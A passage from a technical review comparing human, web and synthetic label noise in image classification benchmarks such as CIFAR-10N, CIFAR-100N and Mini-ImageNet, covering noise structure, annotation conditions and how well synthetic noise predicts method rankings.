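People also overuse some labels. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images of each class, but workers used "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. In CIFAR-10N, they preferred "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer". Uniform noise keeps label counts about equal when the classes are the same size.

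For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label is wrong. So on at least some of these images, a wrong label is more probable than the right one. Uniform noise at a 40% rate never produces this harmful case.

The wrong label often suits the individual picture as well. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) used features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to compare images in Random 1 whose wrong labels a network had learned. It found that the wrong label tended to be that of the nearest cluster of images. *Laplace Sample Information* (2025) measured how much information each training example contributes to a model's weights. Examples with wrong labels contributed more than those with correct ones, but the difference was smaller for the human errors in Aggregate than for random flips. If human errors stand out less, they should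 be harder to detect than uniform noise with methods that look for suspicious labels.

### Testing whether errors depend on the image

Class-dependent noise could copy all of these class confusions if it used the right transition matrix. Wei and colleagues tested whether human errors also depend on the particular image:

1. They trained a network on the official CIFAR-10 labels and used it to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, which are similar for similar images.
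2. They divided the images of each true class into five clusters with similar features.
3. In each cluster, they counted how often workers gave each of the ten labels. If errors depended only on the class, all five clusters of a class would have the same proportions, apart from chance.
4. They generated matched synthetic noise with the same transition matrix as the human labels and counted its labels in the same way.
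5. For each cluster, they computed the squared distance between the human and the synthetic proportions. As a control, they computed the distance between synthetic proportions from two different clusterings, which varied because of random alterations to the images.
6. They repeated this ten times and compared the two sets of distances with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

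The result was $p = 1.8 \times 10^{-36}$, so a difference this large would be extremely unlikely if the errors depended only on the class. When they tested the ten classes separately, the p-value was below 0.05 for nine of them, all except automobile.

The p-value probably exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the ten repetitions reuse the same human labels and so the distances are not independent. The control distances may also be too small. If both clusterings used the same simulated labels, the control distances leave out the chance variation between two separate draws of labels, and the human distances would be larger even if the errors did not depend on the image. The p-value also does not measure how strongly the errors depend on the image.

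The results for CIFAR-100N are more mixed. The test over all classes gave $p = 5.2 \times 10^{-16}$, but about 50 of the 100 classes showed no significant dependence on the image. Wei and colleagues conclude that human noise may be class-dependent for some classes. That is possible, but each cluster in CIFAR-100N contains only about 100 images, against about 1,000 in CIFAR-10N, so the test could easily have missed a weak dependence.

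Workers in CIFAR-10N tend to repeat each other's mistakes. If the three labels for each image contained independent uniform flips at the observed rates, about 6% of majority votes would be wrong. The actual rate is 9.03%, which is higher than even the 8.3% that independent errors would produce if each class had only one possible wrong answer. The published figures also imply that all three workers gave the same wrong label for roughly 250 images, whereas uniform flips would produce about three such cases. Differences between classes and between groups of workers account for some of this, but a researcher who simulated several annotators with uniform noise would still overestimate how well majority voting works.

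CIFAR-10H offers more direct evidence because it has about 50 labels per image. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 judgements on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. *Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) reports an average accuracy of 95%, but accuracy on single images ranged from 0% to 100%. Everyone agreed on about 34% of the images. If each label had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, all the workers would be right on only about 7%. Some classes are easier than others, which explains part of the extra agreement, but differences between classes can't explain an image that nobody labelled correctly, unless its official label is wrong.

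### How pay, time limits and screening matter

About 5% of the individual labels in CIFAR-10H are wrong, compared with about 18% in CIFAR-10N. Both datasets use the same classes and draw their images from the same collection, so the difference must come mainly from the workers and the way they worked.

| | CIFAR-10N | CIFAR-10H |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for ten images | $0.03, plus a possible bonus | $0.075 |
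| Time limit | Two minutes for ten images | None |
| Average time per image | 4.7 seconds | At most 4.5 seconds |
| Practice | None reported | Repeated until 75% correct |
| Attention checks | None | An easy image after every 20 |
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 160 × 160 |

Wei and colleagues attribute the lower noise rate mainly to screening, which they argue makes CIFAR-10H less representative of real human noise. But the attention checks removed only 14 of about 2,570 workers. Even if those 14 had got every image wrong, keeping them would have raised the noise rate by about half a percentage point. The practice rounds may have mattered more, by training workers or driving away careless ones, and the larger images may also have helped. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time on CIFAR-10, so their separate effects are unknown.

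The time limit probably mattered little. CIFAR-10N workers had 120 seconds and took 47 on average. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (Lim, Larson and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the CIFAR-10H response times and found that 2,425 workers spent longer on the images they got wrong and 118 spent longer on those they got right. This suggests that difficult images cause more of the errors than haste does. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) likewise found only a slight relationship between time and accuracy when workers annotated videos.

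Very short viewing times increase labelling errors and change which images people mislabel. Lim and colleagues asked three groups of ten people to identify dog breeds from photographs shown for 100, 1,000 or 2,500 milliseconds. Average accuracy was 88%, 98% and 96% respectively, counting two similar terriers as one breed. Cutting the time from 1,000 to 100 milliseconds lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on photographs where the dog was small, but by only 7 points on photographs of dark dogs. The groups were small, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that noise collected under one set of conditions may be a poor model of noise under another.

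Errors also depend on who does the labelling. Wei and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images into ten batches at random, yet the noise rate in Random 2 was 12.92% in one batch and 28.20% in another. Random batches of 5,000 images are too large to differ this much in difficulty, so the workers must have differed. The researchers suspect that more people in the worst batch deliberately gave careless answers.

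CIFAR-10N is therefore best seen as an example of loosely controlled crowdsourcing. Researchers who use Mechanical Turk normally require workers to have at least 100 accepted tasks and a 95% acceptance rate, according to *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), but Wei and colleagues set no such requirement. For the original CIFAR labels, students paid by the hour checked whether the images found with a class's search term showed that class, which left almost no errors in CIFAR-10.

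The common confusions seem to vary less between labelling projects than the noise rate does. The most confused pairs in CIFAR-10H were cats and dogs, horses and deer, and automobiles and trucks, much as in CIFAR-10N. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found that when CIFAR-10H workers disagreed, their second most common answer usually came from a related class. A simulator could plausibly reuse one project's class confusions for another, but it would need a new estimate of the noise rate.

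### Where error ends and disagreement begins

Some CIFAR-100 photographs with the official label "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and workers tended to label them "man". Wei and colleagues count this as an error because it differs from the official label, although the pictures do show a man. They expected such cases to become more common as the number of classes grows. Relabelling of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, supports this. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes a relabelling of 625 ImageNet classes, in which about 40% of images had several valid labels and about 5% had none. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that its relabelling of ImageNet also required changing the class definitions.

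*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* reports that CIFAR-10 also has images that may belong to none of its ten classes, such as "deer" that look like moose.

In other cases, people disagree about a single object or sentence. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) calls real differences between annotators "label variation", which may come from ambiguity, subjective judgement or several plausible answers. Plank argues that treating all this variation as noise wrongly assumes that every example has one correct label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) similarly argues that reducing several people's answers to one label forces models to be confident about ambiguous cases. To avoid this, Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the full spread of answers in CIFAR-10H, and accuracy improved slightly.

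Whether researchers treat the official labels as true affects how they screen workers. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) collected new labels for the 886 CIFAR-10H images on which people disagreed most. It never excluded workers for low accuracy alone, because that would assume the official labels are true.

In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues proposed a way to separate errors from valid disagreement. Four annotators judged whether the first sentence in each of 500 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it rejected all their own explanations for it. Counting each label once per pair, 129 of the 878 labels (about 15%) were errors. The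 pairs still had 1.5 valid labels each on average. These figures are not typical of text datasets, because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a similar result for two datasets of human preferences between language-model answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, but fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors.

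How researchers define an error can affect whether errors depend on the example. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed the VariErr labels with a statistical model that separates the effects of the item, the annotator and momentary lapses. They first counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. Under this definition, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, although this is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves.

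They then counted only answers that the annotators later rejected themselves. The variation between items fell almost to zero (0.05), while the variation between annotators rose to 1.19, though this second figure is uncertain because there were only four annotators. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the apparent instance-dependent noise in this dataset is disagreement about ambiguous sentences.

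Even an expert's labels can be inconsistent. *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026) compared volunteers' labels for cloudy camera images with those of one reference annotator. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as "cloudy" and "obscured". But when the reference annotator relabelled 232 images three months later, 54% of the exact labels changed. Most of the changes were small. Among the 161 images that got a visibility category both times, 94% stayed within one category of the original. It would therefore be hard to justify calling the volunteers' answers wrong just because they didn't match the reference annotator's exact categories.

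Clearer evidence doesn't necessarily remove disagreement either. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) asked the same people to judge a statement against a written description and against an image. Disagreement fell for some statements and rose for others, with no clear overall decrease.

The damage and ranking tests measure clean-test accuracy, which still scores answers against the official labels. A model that answers "man" for a photograph labelled "flatfish" is marked wrong even if a man is in the picture. Valid alternative labels matter more for the resemblance test, because a uniform flip would name a second object in the photograph only by chance.

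Most of the errors in CIFAR-10N are probably ordinary mistakes, because the CIFAR-10H workers made less than a third as many errors on similar images. CIFAR-100N has no such comparison and only one label per image, so the share of its 40% noise rate that comes from disagreement rather than mistakes is unknown.

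## Image experiments with human labels: accuracy gaps and method rankings

Because Wei and colleagues relabelled images whose correct labels were already known, they could train the same network on human errors and on simulated ones, then compare accuracy on the same clean test set. On CIFAR-10, the simulated noise reduced accuracy much less than the human errors did, and most methods ranked differently under the two kinds of noise. On CIFAR-100, both the accuracy loss and the method rankings were close to those under human errors.

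### The matched comparison

For each set of human labels, Wei and colleagues calculated the transition matrix and drew synthetic labels from it. The human and synthetic labels therefore have about the same noise rate and class confusions. If workers labeled a quarter of the trucks "automobile", about a quarter also have that label in the synthetic version, but those trucks were chosen at random.

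They trained each method five times on each version. The network was ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, and training lasted 100 epochs (passes through the data) with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. The main exceptions were DivideMix and ELR+, which kept their own default settings. ELR+ is a version of early-learning regularisation that uses two networks and blended training images.

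The synthetic labels in this experiment are class-dependent, so they match human labels more closely than uniform noise would. The noise rate and the confused classes are the same in both sets of labels, so any gap between their results must come from which images within a class are mislabeled. Uniform noise, which the experiment did not include, would also differ from human labels in which classes are confused.

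### Accuracy gaps

The table shows results for standard cross-entropy training, which reached 92.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.70% on CIFAR-100 with the official labels. The last column is the accuracy lost with synthetic labels divided by the accuracy lost with human labels.

| Label set | Noise rate | Accuracy, synthetic labels | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy gap | Share of the damage reproduced |
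|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 9.03% | 92.12 | 87.77 | 4.35 | 16% |
| Random 1 | 17.23% | 91.03 | 85.02 | 6.01 | 24% |
| Random 2 | 18.12% | 90.96 | 86.46 | 4.50 | 30% |
| Random 3 | 17.64% | 90.98 | 85.16 | 5.82 | 25% |
| Worst | 40.21% | 86.69 | 77.69 | 9.00 | 41% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.20% | 56.70 | 55.50 | 1.20 | 94% |

On CIFAR-10, a network trained on human labels with 9% errors (the Aggregate labels) was only about one point more accurate than a network trained on labels with 40% synthetic errors. Someone using simulated noise to decide whether to pay for relabelling would have expected correcting these human labels to raise accuracy by 0.8 points, but the real gain was about 5 points.

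The 1.20-point gap on CIFAR-100N is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. The five synthetic runs had a standard deviation of 1.26 points, so the gap is less than two standard errors from zero.

Gaps also differ between methods. The next table lists the 18 methods that Wei and colleagues tested on both versions of Worst, ordered by synthetic score. Tied methods each get the average of their ranks.

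| Method | Approach | Synthetic accuracy (rank) | Human accuracy (rank) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | Selection and semi-supervised learning | 93.55 (1) | 92.56 (1) | 0.99 |
| ELR+ | Early-learning regularisation, two networks | 87.38 (2) | 91.09 (2) | −3.71 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | Robust loss | 87.12 (3) | 80.66 (13) | 6.46 |
| Negative label smoothing | Adjusted labels | 86.99 (4) | 82.99 (9) | 4.00 |
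| Forward | Loss correction | 86.87 (5) | 79.79 (16) | 7.08 |
| Backward | Loss correction | 86.80 (6) | 77.61 (18) | 9.19 |
| Positive label smoothing | Adjusted labels | 86.71 (7) | 82.76 (10) | 3.95 |
| Standard training | None | 86.69 (8) | 77.69 (17) | 9.00 |
| Peer loss | Robust loss | 86.67 (9.5) | 82.00 (12) | 4.67 |
| F-Div | Robust loss | 86.67 (9.5) | 82.53 (11) | 4.14 |
| Co-teaching+ | Selection | 85.89 (11) | 83.26 (8) | 2.63 |
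| JoCoR | Selection | 85.80 (12.5) | 83.37 (7) | 2.43 |
| CAL | Correction for instance-dependent noise | 85.80 (12.5) | 85.36 (3) | 0.44 |
| Co-teaching | Selection | 85.74 (14) | 83.83 (4) | 1.91 |
| CORES² | Selection for instance-dependent noise | 85.27 (15) | 83.60 (5) | 1.67 |
| VolMinNet | Estimated transition matrix | 83.58 (16) | 80.53 (14) | 3.05 |
| T-Revision | Estimated transition matrix | 83.57 (17) | 80.48 (15) | 3.09 |
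| ELR | Early-learning regularisation | 81.94 (18) | 83.58 (6) | −1.64 |

The 0.99 gap for DivideMix is the difference between the two published accuracies. Wei and colleagues' summary of the gaps lists 0.29, apparently because the DivideMix row is shifted by one column.

Standard training, Forward, Backward and generalised cross-entropy have the largest gaps. The methods that select examples lose two or three points on human labels. ELR did better on human labels than on synthetic ones in all five CIFAR-10N sets. On Worst, this reflects its synthetic score, the lowest of the 18, more than any particular strength on human errors. The negative gap for ELR+ is less certain because its synthetic runs had a standard deviation of 2.66 points.

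On CIFAR-100N, the 18 accuracy gaps range from −0.85 to 1.85 points, with a median of 0.5, and seven methods did better on the human labels.

### What networks learn from the wrong labels

Wei and colleagues also tracked memorisation during standard training. They counted an image as memorised once the network gave any class a probability above 0.95. On the Aggregate, Random 1 and Worst label sets, the network memorised images more readily with human labels than with the matched synthetic labels. They attribute this to people mislabelling misleading or ambiguous images, whose wrong labels are easier to fit.

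This criterion measures only confidence. A network can be confident in a wrong label because it has stored the label of that particular image, or because it has learned a general pattern that leads to the same mistake. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* separates the two with a definition that compares training with and without the example:

$$\text{memorisation}_i = P(\text{predict } \tilde y_i \mid i \text{ in training set}) - P(\text{predict } \tilde y_i \mid i \text{ left out}),$$

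where $\tilde y_i$ is the label of example $i$ in the dataset. The researchers chose a set of wrong labels from Random 1 and an equal number of correct ones. They trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of this set, and then repeated the procedure with synthetic labels drawn from the same transition matrix.

They expected the human errors to have lower memorisation scores, but more of the synthetic errors had low scores. A score is low if the two probabilities are both high, meaning that the network predicts the wrong label even when it has never seen it. It is also low if both are near zero, meaning that the network doesn't learn the label even when it is in the training set. More of the human errors were of the first kind, while the synthetic errors were often of the second.

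For example, human annotators often labelled a group of very similar deer pictures "horse". A network that never saw the label of one such picture could infer that label from the others, and can then make the same mistake on test images. When a deer picture is mislabelled at random, most similar pictures have correct labels, so the wrong label is harder to fit and does less harm if the network ignores it.

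This is a plausible explanation for the gap in standard training, but the evidence is a difference in density on a scatter plot, so it's unclear how much of the gap it explains. Unlike the copying learner in the theory section, which reproduced scattered and concentrated errors equally, the real network seems to have ignored many of the scattered errors and learned the concentrated ones.

### Method rankings

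Wei and colleagues published the accuracies but no measure of how well the rankings agree, so the correlations below are a new calculation from their tables. Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings of $n$ methods:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. On Worst, generalised cross-entropy falls from 3rd to 13th and adds 100 to the sum, as does Co-teaching by rising from 14th to 4th. The sum over all 18 methods is 970, so $\rho = 1 - 5820/5814$, or 0.00.

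The second column of the table leaves out DivideMix and ELR+, which rank first and second on both versions of every label set. The third column replaces the synthetic ranking with the ranking of the same 18 methods trained on the official labels, with no added noise.

| Human label set | Synthetic ranking, all 18 methods | Synthetic ranking, without the top two | Clean-label ranking, all 18 methods |
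|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Random 1 | 0.09 | −0.29 | 0.72 |
| Random 2 | 0.25 | −0.06 | 0.72 |
| Random 3 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Worst | 0.00 | −0.43 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.06 |

The best two methods are the same with synthetic labels as with human labels in every comparison. Someone who has the resources to run DivideMix would have chosen it using either kind of label, with no loss of accuracy.

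Synthetic labels were a poorer guide to the ranking of the other 16 methods on CIFAR-10. For Worst, generalised cross-entropy ranked first of the 16 on the synthetic labels but reached only 80.66% on the human labels. The 16 methods averaged 81.88% on the human labels, and the best of them, CAL, reached 85.36%. For Random 1, Forward ranked first of the 16 on the synthetic labels but scored 86.88% on the human labels, compared with 91.46% for ELR.

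On CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods trained on clean labels predicted the human-label ranking better than the ranking under matched synthetic noise did. The top two methods don't fully explain this, since the clean-label correlation on Worst is still 0.44 without them. The reverse is true on CIFAR-100N, where the clean ranking is almost useless as a predictor and the synthetic one is very good. The CIFAR-10 result shows how little the synthetic labels added on that dataset, but it doesn't mean researchers should test robustness on clean data.

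### Whether chance explains the reordering

Many of the synthetic scores are close together. On Worst, 12 of the 18 methods lie between 85.74% and 87.12%, and standard training, peer loss and F-Div are within 0.02 points of one another. Rerunning the experiments would probably change the order of some of these methods.

The three Random sets provide a check, because they contain labels for the same images at similar noise rates. If chance determined the order of the methods, the rankings on these sets would disagree with each other regardless of the kind of noise. They don't:

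| Rankings compared across Random 1, 2 and 3 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Human labels against other human labels | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Synthetic labels against other synthetic labels | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| Human labels against their matched synthetic labels | 0.09 to 0.31 |

Methods rank differently under synthetic noise than under human labels. The synthetic ranking is fairly reproducible, though less stable than the human one, as the close scores would suggest. These comparisons use the same images and training recipe, so the high correlations don't show that a ranking would carry over to other datasets.

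On Worst, 77 of the 151 untied pairs of methods change order between synthetic and human labels, which gives a Kendall's tau of about −0.02. In 45 of those 77 pairs, the difference between the two methods exceeds three standard errors on both kinds of labels. Co-teaching, for example, trails standard training by 0.95 points on synthetic labels and leads it by 6.14 on human labels. The standard errors reflect only variation between the five training runs, not variation between groups of workers.

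Four methods (standard training, Forward, Backward and generalised cross-entropy) account for 30 of the 45 clear reversals, each time by beating another method on synthetic labels and losing to it on human labels. Without these four, the correlation on Worst rises from 0.00 to 0.31. Forward and Backward assume that errors depend only on the class, which holds for the synthetic labels but not the human ones. CAL and CORES², designed for instance-dependent noise, rise from the lower half of the ranking on synthetic labels to 3rd and 5th on human labels. A simulation that satisfies a method's assumptions can therefore make the method look better than it would on real labels.

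Eighteen methods are a small sample, and several are variants of one another. If they were a random sample of all noise-robust methods, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value between about −0.5 and 0.5. The data rule out strong agreement on Worst, but not moderate agreement.

### Why CIFAR-100N is different

CIFAR-100N and Worst have almost exactly the same noise rate, so the rate can't explain why the synthetic labels work so much better on CIFAR-100N. The way researchers built Worst, by picking out wrong answers, can't explain it either, because the Random sets contain ordinary single answers, as CIFAR-100N does, and their correlations are also low.

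The immediate reason is that the gaps differ less between methods on CIFAR-100N than on Worst, while the synthetic scores are further apart. The gaps span 2.7 points on CIFAR-100N and 12.9 points on Worst. Most of the synthetic scores on Worst lie within 1.4 points of each other, while those on CIFAR-100N run from 50.91% to 62.20% even without the top two methods.

The gaps on CIFAR-100N may be so small because, with 100 classes, the class itself predicts most of what people will get wrong. "Snake" is a narrower category than any of the CIFAR-10 animals, in that people mostly confuse its members with a few similar things, such as worms. The transition matrix would then capture most of the harmful structure in the label noise. In CIFAR-10, a class such as "deer" contains both easy pictures and groups of pictures that look like horses, and a single row of the matrix averages over them. This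 explanation fits the inconclusive statistical evidence that errors depend on the image in only some CIFAR-100N classes.

For a few CIFAR-100N classes, the most common label is wrong, and matched noise reproduces this. Both kinds of noise would therefore mislead even an ideal learner about those classes.

The number of training images per class may matter too. CIFAR-100 has 500 and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so a network trained on CIFAR-100 has fewer examples of the human errors within each class to learn from. Training on a tenth of CIFAR-10N would help separate this explanation from the number of classes. Wei and colleagues did not run such an experiment, and for now we can only guess which explanation is right.

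### Uniform noise and human labels side by side

Some recent papers test new methods on both uniform noise and CIFAR-N. They compare fewer methods than Wei and colleagues did and usually don't match the synthetic noise to the human noise, but they include the uniform flips that the matched experiment lacks.

*PENEX* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2025) proposes a loss that penalises mistakes exponentially and tests it on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. It compares this loss with cross-entropy and three common alternatives: label smoothing, which trains the model towards less certain labels; the confidence penalty, which discourages confident predictions; and focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples. Accuracies are in percent.

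| Loss | Official labels | 20% uniform noise | 40% uniform noise | Human labels (CIFAR-10N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PENEX | 79.3 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.7 |
| Label smoothing | 78.9 | 69.7 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| Confidence penalty | 78.6 | 68.5 | 56.3 | 70.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 78.5 | 68.2 | 56.9 | 69.7 |
| Focal loss | 77.8 | 66.4 | 56.5 | 67.8 |

PENEX leads at both uniform noise rates and ties with label smoothing on human labels. Apart from that tie, the five losses rank in the same order at 20% uniform noise as on human labels. The order is also the same on the official labels, so the agreement may reflect how well each loss trains this network and have little to do with noise. Uniform noise added only a lead for PENEX over label smoothing, 1.5 points at the 40% rate, which disappeared on human labels.

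Kladny and colleagues do not specify in their results table which CIFAR-10N label set they used for the human column, so the accuracy gap can only be estimated by assuming one. With cross-entropy, they report 69.7% accuracy on human labels and 72.4% at 10% uniform noise. Interpolating between their results at 10% and 20% gives about 69% at the noise rate of the Random sets. If they used one of those sets, uniform noise lowered accuracy about as much as human errors did, both for cross-entropy and for the other four losses. If they used Aggregate, human errors lowered accuracy with cross-entropy by about three points more than uniform noise would have at the same rate.

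*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because its 40% uniform noise has nearly the same rate as the noise in Worst and CIFAR-100N. The researchers turn ordinary losses into symmetric ones, which Ghosh and colleagues proved tolerate uniform noise. The simplest, the unhinged loss, is linear in the network's raw outputs. α-MAE combines it with mean absolute error, and SGCE is a symmetric version of generalised cross-entropy. The other three losses in the table are earlier robust losses. The researchers tuned all six on 80% uniform noise and kept the same settings for human labels.

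| Loss | CIFAR-10, 40% uniform | CIFAR-10N Worst | CIFAR-100, 40% uniform | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-MAE | 88.17 | 81.28 | 65.90 | 59.41 |
| SGCE | 87.58 | 78.47 | 63.48 | 56.31 |
| ANL-CE | 87.28 | 80.23 | 61.80 | 56.37 |
| Unhinged | 86.21 | 77.24 | 59.90 | 54.33 |
| NCE+AGCE | 86.16 | 79.91 | 59.74 | 55.96 |
| NCE+RCE | 86.03 | 79.74 | 57.97 | 54.27 |

Every loss did worse on human labels than on uniform noise, by 6.3 to 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 to 7.2 on CIFAR-100. When synthetic noise matches the human class confusions, Wei and colleagues' accuracies give a median gap of only 0.5 points on CIFAR-100. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that uniform noise understates the damage on CIFAR-100 mainly because it gets the class confusions wrong. Matching the confusions seems to help less on CIFAR-10, where generalised cross-entropy still had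 a gap of 6.46 points.

The ranking results resemble those from the larger experiment. α-MAE is best in every column, but SGCE drops from second place under uniform noise to fifth on Worst. The correlation over all six losses is 0.37, compared with 0.89 on CIFAR-100N, though six methods are too few for either number to be strong evidence. When the researchers used hand-picked class confusions on CIFAR-10 instead of uniform flips, the correlation with Worst was 0.47, 0.94 and 0.43 at nominal rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. There is no obvious reason why it should be so much higher at 30%. Clean-label performance did not predict the ranking here either, with a correlation of −0.37, so its success in the 18-method comparison may depend on which methods are included.

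The new method leads or ties under both kinds of noise in both papers. This supports the proxy less than it appears to, because researchers are less likely to propose a loss that wins on uniform noise but does badly on CIFAR-N. The order of the older methods is better evidence, since the researchers had less reason to favour any of them. In Lemire Paquin and colleagues' results, the three older losses keep their order on CIFAR-100N and on Worst, but the lower two are only 0.13 points apart under uniform noise on CIFAR-10.

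Other papers test both kinds of noise but don't allow a comparison of rankings. *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the loss that reduces the influence of examples whose labels are implausible given the model's predictions. With 20% synthetic noise on three image datasets, the term raised accuracy by an average of 1.58 points across four losses. With human labels, adding it to Zhu and colleagues' simple classifier on fixed DINOv2 features raised accuracy from 95.71% to 97.19% on Worst and from 83.17% to 83.95% on CIFAR-100N. No baseline appears in both settings, so the results can't show whether synthetic noise would have ranked the baselines correctly.

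*Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports that several methods with strong results on simulated CIFAR noise did worse on Animal-10N, and suggests that researchers may have tuned them to artificial errors. This is possible, but Animal-10N also has different images and a much lower noise rate than most simulated benchmarks, and the experiment used a different kind of network from ResNet. Any of these could change which methods do well.

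Combining results from separate papers would be even less reliable. At 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, standard training scored 56.9% in Kladny and colleagues' experiment, 58.07% in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* and 69.69% in Lemire Paquin and colleagues'. All three are below the 77.69% that Wei and colleagues obtained on the Worst set of human labels. Much of the difference probably comes from the networks and training recipes, so it is not good evidence that uniform noise does more damage than human error.

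The training recipe and type of noise can also change how useful a robust loss appears. In *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions*, generalised cross-entropy beat standard training by 24 points at 40% uniform noise, but trailed it by 0.8 points when labels flipped between hand-picked classes at a nominal rate of 40%. On the human-annotated Worst label set, Wei and colleagues found that generalised cross-entropy led standard training by 3 points.

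## Image experiments with labels from the web: less damage, smaller gains from robust methods

Human errors on CIFAR-10 did more damage than simulated errors at the same noise rate, but Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for web labels. Standard training lost less accuracy to wrong web labels than to uniform flips, and noise-robust methods brought smaller gains on web noise.

### Building the benchmark

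The benchmark has two parts. Mini-ImageNet covers 100 of the ImageNet classes, and Stanford Cars has 196 classes, each a make, model and year of car. Jiang and colleagues made the web-noise versions in four steps:

1. They searched Google Images for each class name and also used the original training pictures as queries. Text searches supplied 82% of the images in the final benchmark.
2. They removed near-duplicates of the test images.
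3. Three to five people looked at each image and said whether its label was correct, and the majority decided. They disagreed on only 11% of the images. The roughly 800,000 judgements turned up 54,400 wrongly labelled images for Mini-ImageNet and 12,629 for Stanford Cars.
4. They replaced a chosen share of the original images in each class with wrongly labelled web images for that class. The ten noise rates were 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80%.

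At a 20% noise rate, a fifth of the ladybug pictures are replaced by pictures that a search for ladybugs wrongly returned. Some of these show flies and other insects that are not among the 100 classes. Researchers call such errors open-set noise, as opposed to closed-set noise, where the true class is one of the 100. Open-set noise can also be simulated, and *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) tested methods on a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% open-set noise.

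For the uniform version, Jiang and colleagues kept every image and flipped the chosen share of labels. The two versions therefore contain different images as well as different errors. For Mini-ImageNet, the uniform-noise version has 60,000 training images and the web-noise version has 50,000, because some classes had too few web images with wrong labels.

They trained a large image classifier, Inception-ResNet-v2, both from scratch and from a network already trained on ImageNet. They tuned each method separately at every noise rate and mainly reported its peak accuracy, the highest accuracy it reached on clean test data at any point in training.

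### Damage and gains

MentorMix, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, combines MixUp with MentorNet, an older method that weights each training example based on its loss. In each batch, MentorMix gives a weight of 1 to examples with a loss below a moving threshold and 0 to the rest. It then draws a partner for every example, favouring partners with a weight of 1, and blends the two. The original example makes up the larger part of the blend if its weight is 1 and the smaller part if its weight is 0, so examples with suspicious labels stay in the training set but have less influence.

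The table shows peak accuracy on Mini-ImageNet for networks trained from scratch.

| Noise rate | Standard, uniform | Standard, web | MentorMix, uniform | MentorMix, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 70.9 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| 20% | 63.0 | 68.3 | 73.9 | 70.1 |
| 40% | 56.9 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| 50% | 52.9 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| 80% | 25.9 | 48.8 | 59.9 | 50.2 |
| Average of all ten rates | 58.3 | 64.9 | 70.9 | 67.0 |

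With standard training, 40% uniform noise lowered accuracy by 16.2 points, and 40% web noise lowered it by 6.4. The difference was larger on Stanford Cars, where standard training from scratch reached 14.6% accuracy with 50% uniform noise and 70.6% with 50% web noise.

At 50% noise, MentorMix added 16.3 points on uniform noise but only 2.4 on web noise. It added 3.4 points on the web version even at a noise rate of zero, so its small gain at 50% may have little to do with wrong labels.

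Averaged over the ten noise rates, standard training is 6.6 points less accurate with uniform noise than with web noise, while MentorMix, the best robust method, is 3.9 points more accurate. Uniform noise therefore overstates the damage that web noise does under standard training and understates the damage that remains with MentorMix.

In the web version, the correct and wrong images come from different sources, and a network might learn to tell them apart, which could distort the comparison. Jiang and colleagues checked this by building a version entirely from web images. Across the ten noise rates, the standard deviation of final accuracy was 6.8 points in this version, 8.8 in the main web version and 19.5 under uniform noise. Web noise therefore does less damage even when the sources aren't mixed. Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison of methods on this version.

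### Method rankings

The next table gives the averages for all seven methods trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet. Bootstrap mixes the given labels with the model's own predictions, dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and S-Model adds a layer that learns how likely each class is to be mislabeled as another.

| Method | Uniform noise (rank) | Web noise (rank) | Accuracy gap |
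|---|---|---|---|
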